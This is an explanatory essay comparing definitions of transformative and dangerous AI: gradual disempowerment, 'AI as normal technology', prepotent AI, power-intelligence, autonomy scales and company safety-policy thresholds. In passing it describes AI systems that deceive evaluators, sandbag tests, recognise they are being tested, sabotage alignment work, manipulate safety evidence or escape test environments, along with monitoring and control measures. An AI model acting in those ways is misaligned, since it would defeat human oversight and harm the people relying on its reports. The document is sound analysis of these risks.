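Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. If AI then replaced every worker and raised output to $1,000, the owners would receive all of it. Because the owners are people, humans as a group would still receive all the income, but a family with no shares would receive nothing. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, this leads to an extreme concentration of power among a few people, not to the disempowerment of everyone.

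Kulveit and colleagues cite the industrial revolution, when England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the wealth. This shows that owners can lose out when an economy changes quickly, but the people who displaced them were also human. Defenders of the argument have replied online that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that someone who lives on investments has no wage to fall back on if enforcement fails. They add that formal ownership can stop giving the owner control, much as Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them. Critics answered that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Parliament had to fight a war against Charles I.

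Competition looks less overwhelming when only a few countries and companies lead in AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether a few dozen leaders would compete until they had all lost power when they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. It roughly guesses that cases in which everyone loses power even though engineers have solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

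Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". An AI that served a ministry might protect the ministry's budget and procedures rather than the minister or the public. Whether anyone would call it aligned depends on whose wishes count. Leaders might also accept, without being deceived, a bargain that left them rich and powerful for life and handed everything to AI afterwards. Better advice might not change their minds.

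Changing "everyone" to "nearly everyone" matters less than it seems to when judging whether the outcome would be a catastrophe. If a few hundred owners and officials permanently kept all the power, most of humanity would still have lost it. Unlike misuse, this could happen without anyone planning it.

The objection about time is harder to answer. A gradual process gives people years to see what is happening. By then they would understand it much better than anyone does now, and they could use AI to help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process would damage the institutions people use to correct mistakes. They also note that the more costly limits on AI are, the more reason companies have to evade them. They propose tracking early signs, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Such figures would help only if governments acted on them while voters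 still had influence.

Handing over decisions might even be good for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that human leaders are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could get people more of what they want. A patient who follows her doctor's advice hasn't lost control of her treatment, because she can ask for reasons and go to another doctor. Likewise, people keep control over the decisions they delegate to AI, however many, as long as they can take them back.

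The notes also give a version of the argument that their writer finds more convincing than expected. In this version, AI stays slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. Hundreds of firms sell it, and customers prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People gradually come to think it fine for AI to spend resources on projects of no value to anyone. Such mild misalignment might not last, though, because millions of very capable AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime. They might solve the problem, or turn out to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would bring back the familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

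### The case that people will keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the premise that transformative AI takes control away from people. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so a technology can be both normal and transformative. In their view, AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and doing so doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI's large effects to take decades and people to spend more and more of their working time controlling it.

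Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on dividing "intelligence" into capability and power, as they do in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes. An AI that could run a hospital better than any human manager would have the capability. To have power over the hospital, it would also need access to patients' records, authority over staff and a board willing to appoint it. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence expect more capable models to become more powerful almost automatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

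In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why better AI wouldn't simply remove these barriers. Benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, so people can set limits each time they decide to use it. Many of those limits lie outside the AI, and it can't overcome them by improving its own design. A licensing law, for example, applies no matter how capable the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control an AI without first aligning it, and that this isn't particularly hard.

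They support the claim about slow adoption with a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Adoption has been much faster in software, where there are few licensing rules and work is easy to test. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by September 2026. Both facts support the view that outside barriers affect how much authority people hand over. They also suggest that people can hand over a great deal within a year or two where those barriers are low.

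*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, and that people can't control AI without technical breakthroughs. The second claim has some force for an AI that hides its behaviour or breaks out of its test environment, because a licensing law works only if inspectors can tell what the AI is doing. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* raises a different worry. Narayanan and Kapoor appear to accept that AI could make most of a chief executive's decisions for him. When machines replaced muscle power in the industrial revolution, people moved to work that used their brains, and it isn't clear what work they would do if machines took over that too.

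Even if AI systems gained power, people wouldn't necessarily lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI will acquire substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. People and AI systems could both have more money and useful technology than before. But that would be little comfort if the AI systems had enough power to overrule people whenever the two disagreed.

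Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability doesn't turn into authority by itself. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, since people also hand over the authority in their account. The two groups differ mainly on whether people can still take it back after competition has rewarded those who handed over the most. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

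### Two power grids with equal output

Two cities, Alder and Birch, each have a million homes and an AI that runs the electricity grid. The AI decides which power stations to use, buys fuel and schedules repairs. Both grids deliver four terawatt-hours a year, with the same number of power cuts. Any measure of AI's impact based on output would give the two cities the same score.

| Ability | Alder | Birch |
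| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand | Engineers review a sample of the AI's decisions and its reasons for them | Only the AI has an up-to-date plan of the network |
| Correct | The city can reverse any decision, and the supplier must fix faults within a week | Thousands of automatic contracts depend on the AI's settings, so nobody dares to change them |
| Stop | Engineers run the grid by hand one day a month | Nobody has run the grid by hand for ten years |
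| Replace | Two other suppliers keep their systems ready | The only other supplier has closed |

One summer, both AIs begin cutting power to poor districts on hot afternoons, because this keeps the total number of power cuts low. Neither AI has the goal of hurting anyone, and neither would resist an order to stop. Alder's engineers find the pattern in their sample and reverse the decision the same day. In Birch, residents complain and officials agree with them, but don't know which setting to change or what else would fail if they changed it. They could switch the AI off, but then the whole city would lose power.

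Birch didn't choose this outcome in any single decision. Alder's 30 standby engineers cost $6 million a year, or $6 per home. The company that runs Birch's grid kept the same amount as profit, and for ten years Birch's residents had service as good as Alder's.

The saving was probably a bad bargain for the city. Suppose that once in 20 years a fault forces each city to switch its AI off, and that Alder needs two days to restore power while Birch needs 60. On average, Alder loses 0.1 days of power a year and Birch loses 3. If a day without electricity costs a household $50, each home in Birch loses an extra $145 a year on average to save the company $6. The company has little reason to mind, because households bear most of the loss. A company that kept its engineers voluntarily would have to charge more than its rivals or accept lower profits, for a benefit that customers might not notice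 for 20 years.

A law could settle the matter by requiring every grid company to keep standby engineers, so that all would bear the same cost and none could gain by dismissing its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor have this sort of control in mind, and it needs no technical breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues would ask whether the legislators still understood the grid well enough to write the law, and whether they still depended on the voters who would benefit from it.

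Birch can still recover by borrowing engineers from Alder while it trains its own. If every grid company had saved the $6, Birch would have no engineers to borrow.

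## Definitions and safety thresholds that name the missing properties

A writer can put agency or control into the definition instead of leaving it to a later premise. The argument then needs one fewer step, but someone has to show that a real system meets the definition.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as significantly as everything humanity has done so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if that change would be unstoppable. A change is unstoppable if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if they all agreed to try. Prepotent AI is therefore roughly the subset of Karnofsky's transformative AI whose effects people can't stop.

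The condition about agreement makes this definition stricter than Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's practical irreversibility. People could give up the QWERTY keyboard if they all agreed to, so it wouldn't meet the condition. Or suppose every shop replaces its staff with AI only because its rivals do. If the owners could reverse this by acting together, the AI isn't prepotent, even if they never manage to agree. The early stages of gradual disempowerment would often fall outside the definition for this reason.

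Critch and Krueger deliberately leave agency out of their definition of "AI system", which covers any collection of automated decision-making units, whether people would call it a tool, an agent or a society of machines. They avoid starting from superintelligence partly because Bostrom's arguments that it would be unstoppable seem to assume something close to a rational agent.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" describes several abilities that could make an AI prepotent. It might do science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, and expand its work in the physical world as human industry has expanded at the expense of animals. It might persuade nations to hand over their resources. Or it might copy itself and use up resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. A virus, which doesn't plan anything, can kill a far more intelligent host this way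 because it only has to overwhelm the immune system.

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI "misaligned" if humanity could not survive its deployment. They define misalignment by its result, whereas Carlsmith requires the behaviour to come from the system's objectives. A self-copying program with no objectives could therefore be misaligned under Critch and Krueger's definition but not under Carlsmith's.

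The argument that unstoppable change would lead to extinction relies on a further premise, that humans are fragile. People need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. A vast and permanent change may be unlikely to breach any particular limit, but it could breach any of many. If there were 20 limits, each with an independent 5% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

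That reasoning applies to an AI picked at random, which Critch and Krueger compare to a planet picked at random. Developers don't build AI at random, and they presumably want to survive. Critch and Krueger accept that the real risk depends on how much effort people put into safety, and they don't estimate that risk.

Releasing an AI to find out whether it is unstoppable would be unsafe. Engineers could instead measure how fast it copies itself on an isolated network, or practise shutting it down. But a successful shutdown would show only that people could stop the system at the time, since an AI can become prepotent after its release.

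### Power-intelligence

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), published in *AI and Ethics*, argues that AGI is a poor concept for identifying the most dangerous systems because it ignores how other agents affect what an AI can do. The article proposes a formal measure, *power-intelligence*, which is an agent's capacity to influence a class of similar environments that contain several agents. A dangerous AI combines high power-intelligence with relationships, such as competition and dependence, that might give it an incentive to harm others.

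An AI agent might buy wheat for a chain of bakeries. In a region with hundreds of other buyers, farmers who dislike its offer can sell to someone else. In a region where it is the only buyer, the farmers depend on it, and it could save money by paying so little that some go bankrupt. The software would score the same on an intelligence test in both regions, but its influence and incentives would differ.

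This definition requires an agent but doesn't specify the agent's goals. A buyer that cared about the farmers might never use its position. To check for power-intelligence, researchers could place an agent in many simulated markets and negotiations and measure how much it changes the results. They would have to decide which situations count as similar, and a test based on markets might miss an AI that was good at swaying elections. The definition also fits poorly with the virus-designing program that a terrorist might use, because that program exerts no influence until somebody acts on its output.

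### Ability and autonomy as separate scales

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose a Google DeepMind scheme that rates an AI's ability by how well it performs and how general it is. A "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. The ratings depend on what a system could do, so it can qualify without being deployed.

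Autonomy has its own scale, with six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A consultant does substantial work but only when a person asks it to, while an agent is fully autonomous. Morris and colleagues write that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level is used. The staffed and autonomous laboratories in the PASTA example could therefore run the same model, with the same AGI level, at different levels of autonomy.

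The scheme is less clear about goals. Morris and colleagues list misalignment as a risk of the agent level, but they also say their definition of that level implies an AI that can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. An AI that pursued its own aims against its owners' wishes would be too independent for the expert level and would violate the assumption behind the agent level. The scale works best as a measure of how much autonomy people choose to give an AI, so an AI that took more than it was given wouldn't fit.

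Testing ability requires a set of tasks and a rule about how many the AI must pass. Morris and colleagues don't offer a benchmark and hesitate to say what percentage of tasks is enough. Suppose an AI beats 90% of skilled adults at seven tasks out of ten and 60% of them at the other three. The AI is expert if "most tasks" means six out of ten, but only competent if it means eight.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that no established procedure exists for revising the levels, and that the choice of tests remains tied to the institution that wrote the scheme. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of human cognition as a basis for testing, because existing benchmarks don't cover the full range of cognition or compare AI robustly with people.

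Other critics object to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer five levels of generality. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), notes that to change a whole society, a technology must not only be general but also improve over time, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions. So a high AGI level isn't enough to make an AI transformative, just as a large impact isn't enough to make it autonomous.

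### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, makes autonomy part of his definition of AGI. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (Aguirre, 2025), "full" AGI can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. It could run a company or manage a complex project without needing help or oversight. Aguirre wants governments to stop developers from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system.

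A system can have some of these properties without the others. A self-driving car has considerable autonomy but performs only one task. A predictor like Bengio's Scientist AI might answer every question better than any human expert and still do nothing until asked. Morris and colleagues could rate that predictor as a superintelligence that people use as a consultant. Aguirre would not count it as full AGI. He reserves a separate category, "tool AI", for systems that support human decisions under guaranteed control.

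Even together, the three properties do not specify a system's goals. The same kind of system could do either of two jobs that Aguirre describes for a full AGI: designing treatments and managing clinical trials for a hospital, or hacking and blackmailing thousands of people for a crime syndicate.

Autonomy is easier to observe than goals, because researchers can record how much of a job a system finishes without help. But Aguirre describes his categories as points on a continuum, so lawmakers would have to choose a cut-off. If an AI runs a project for a month and asks its manager one question a week, it isn't obvious whether it should count as autonomous under the law.

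| Definition | Agency | Content of goals | Human ability to stop it | Possible checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepotent AI | Not specified | Not specified | Absent | Tests of self-copying and persuasion, shutdown drills |
| Dangerous AI, based on power-intelligence | Required | Not specified, though relationships might give an incentive to harm | Not specified | Simulations with several agents |
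| Morris and colleagues' levels | On a separate scale of autonomy | Assumed to be aligned at the agent level | Depends on how people use the AI | Comparison with skilled adults, records of who directs the work |
| Aguirre's full AGI | High autonomy required | Not specified | Not specified | Share of expert work completed without help |

### Two kinds of threshold in company policies

A company's safety policy turns a definition into a rule. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, describes the original plan, in which a company would declare it unsafe to train a model with certain abilities unless certain protections were in place. This would push the company to build the protections in time.

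A rule can fail if its wording stops matching the danger it was meant to address. LawAI calls this "governance misspecification". In the 1990s, for example, US export controls defined a high-performance computer as one that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to change the figure six times within a decade.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold based on impact and another that names some of the missing properties. The impact threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself, though Anthropic currently evaluates it only for AI research.

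The other threshold concerns "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Such a system must plausibly be able to commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A system can cross this threshold without having sabotage as a goal, because the test is what it could do if something directed it towards it.

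A company could cross one threshold without crossing the other. A company whose research had sped up enormously through obedient, closely supervised programs might cross only the impact threshold. One making ordinary progress might cross only the misalignment threshold if it let a deceptive agent manage its security.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also used both approaches in the 2025 versions of their policies. Google DeepMind had thresholds for accelerated AI research. Its separate "instrumental reasoning" levels were based on whether a model understood its situation well enough, and was stealthy enough, to significantly undermine human control if the company took no further precautions, which comes close to naming strategic awareness. A large enough increase in the speed of progress could meet OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI listed undermining safeguards and "sandbagging"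 (deliberately performing badly in tests) as areas for further research, without full thresholds.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's impact threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation.

Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A company progressing at double speed would therefore achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one. The threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also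 plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how its threshold applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose research would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, but stayed at full speed with them. AI would have doubled the pace relative to the slowdown, but the company would not have crossed the threshold, because progress might continue at the same rate as before.

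On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this statement with two earlier versions. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. The November 10 version based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed from current models.

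The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the expected course of research. METR had already calculated a speed-up of 1.97, just short of a doubling, from the private figures behind Anthropic's August report. But the November decision rests on forecasts that outsiders can't examine, and the filing doesn't give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

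### What Anthropic then has to show about goals

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to assess systematically how its Claude models tend to behave, including by examining their internal workings. It will publish the findings in risk reports, which at least one outside expert will review. These plans should produce evidence about the models' goals, but they don't set a standard that the evidence has to meet.

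That standard appears in a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that it has not deliberately or accidentally trained its models to have dangerous goals, or that the models are unlikely for other reasons to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The second option means that a company that couldn't determine its models' goals might still argue that monitoring and restricted access would contain them. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the safety research, so a developer should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

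Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its models, it commits to delaying development until it has a strong safety argument. It also commits to matching its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all those with similarly capable models can make such arguments. Neither commitment would require a delay if one careless rival were close behind. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

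The earlier rule was firmer. According to a February 10, 2026 entry in the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), once a model crossed the research threshold then in force, the company had to make a case identifying the main risks from models "pursuing misaligned goals" and explaining how it had reduced them. Two weeks later, a rewritten policy replaced this requirement with the present arrangement. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that at the research threshold the company now commits to pursuing goals in a public roadmap, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

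Karnofsky advocated the change. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post, he thinks the old strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

A company can make real progress on those goals without learning anything about a model's aims. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed a system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. This should make misuse harder, but an AI with hidden aims could still pass all of the system's tests.

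### The cost of added conditions

Anthropic's research threshold doesn't require a model to have dangerous goals. Adding that requirement would probably have made the policy worse, because a company usually learns about a model's goals by investigating, and the threshold is supposed to start the investigation.

Impact-based definitions have other advantages. They cover dangers that don't require an agent, such as misuse and gradual disempowerment. They remain useful if developers build AI that is neither a tool nor an agent in any familiar sense. They also let forecasters use decades of data on growth or years of test scores, whereas there is no comparable record of AI systems' goals.

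Even so, impact is hard to measure. Anthropic reworded its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company also had to rely on expectations, because the research that speeds up progress is over by the time test scores show the effect.

Properties such as deception are harder still to measure, since a deceptive model may recognise that it is being tested. Errors also add up when a definition has several conditions. Suppose a definition requires a system to plan, understand its situation, have dangerous goals and be able to evade control, and that separate tests detect each property 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, inspectors would recognise a system with all four properties only 66% of the time (0.9^4) and wrongly clear about one such system in three.

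Leaving the properties out also has a drawback. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. A figure for the speed of AI progress gives no information about any of these.

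### Keeping the broad term and stating the premises

Another option is to keep "transformative AI" as a broad term and state next to it the premises about agency, goals and control that link it to risk. A forecaster and a safety researcher could then use the same term without having to agree on how AI goes wrong. LawAI expects different terms to suit different purposes.

For example, a government adviser who wants to warn that transformative AI could escape human control by 2030 could replace that warning with four claims that people can dispute separately.

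| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| AI will at least double the pace of AI research. | Test scores, records of research work |
| The systems responsible will plan over months and understand how people could stop them. | How companies assign the work, tests of what the systems know about their situation |
| Some will have objectives that conflict with human control. | Experiments that vary risks and rewards, inspection of the models' internal workings |
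| People will be unable to correct or stop them in time. | Shutdown drills, spare staff, alternative suppliers |

A colleague worried about gradual disempowerment could delete the claims about planning and objectives, add one about AI replacing human labour, and keep the rest. If the adviser had written agency into the definition, the two of them would have needed different terms and might not have noticed how much they agreed.

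The weakness of this approach is that people drop premises when they repeat an argument. A newspaper might report only that AI will double the pace of research and then escape. A richer term such as "prepotent AI" at least includes its condition in the definition.

Lawmakers also can't write a rule as a list of probabilities, because they need a threshold for when a company's duties begin. A law could use impact as the threshold and require the company to address each of the other claims with evidence, which would make Anthropic's recommendation compulsory. It would still need a second threshold, based on access and the capacity for subterfuge, to cover an AI that was very good at hacking and persuasion but had not sped up research.
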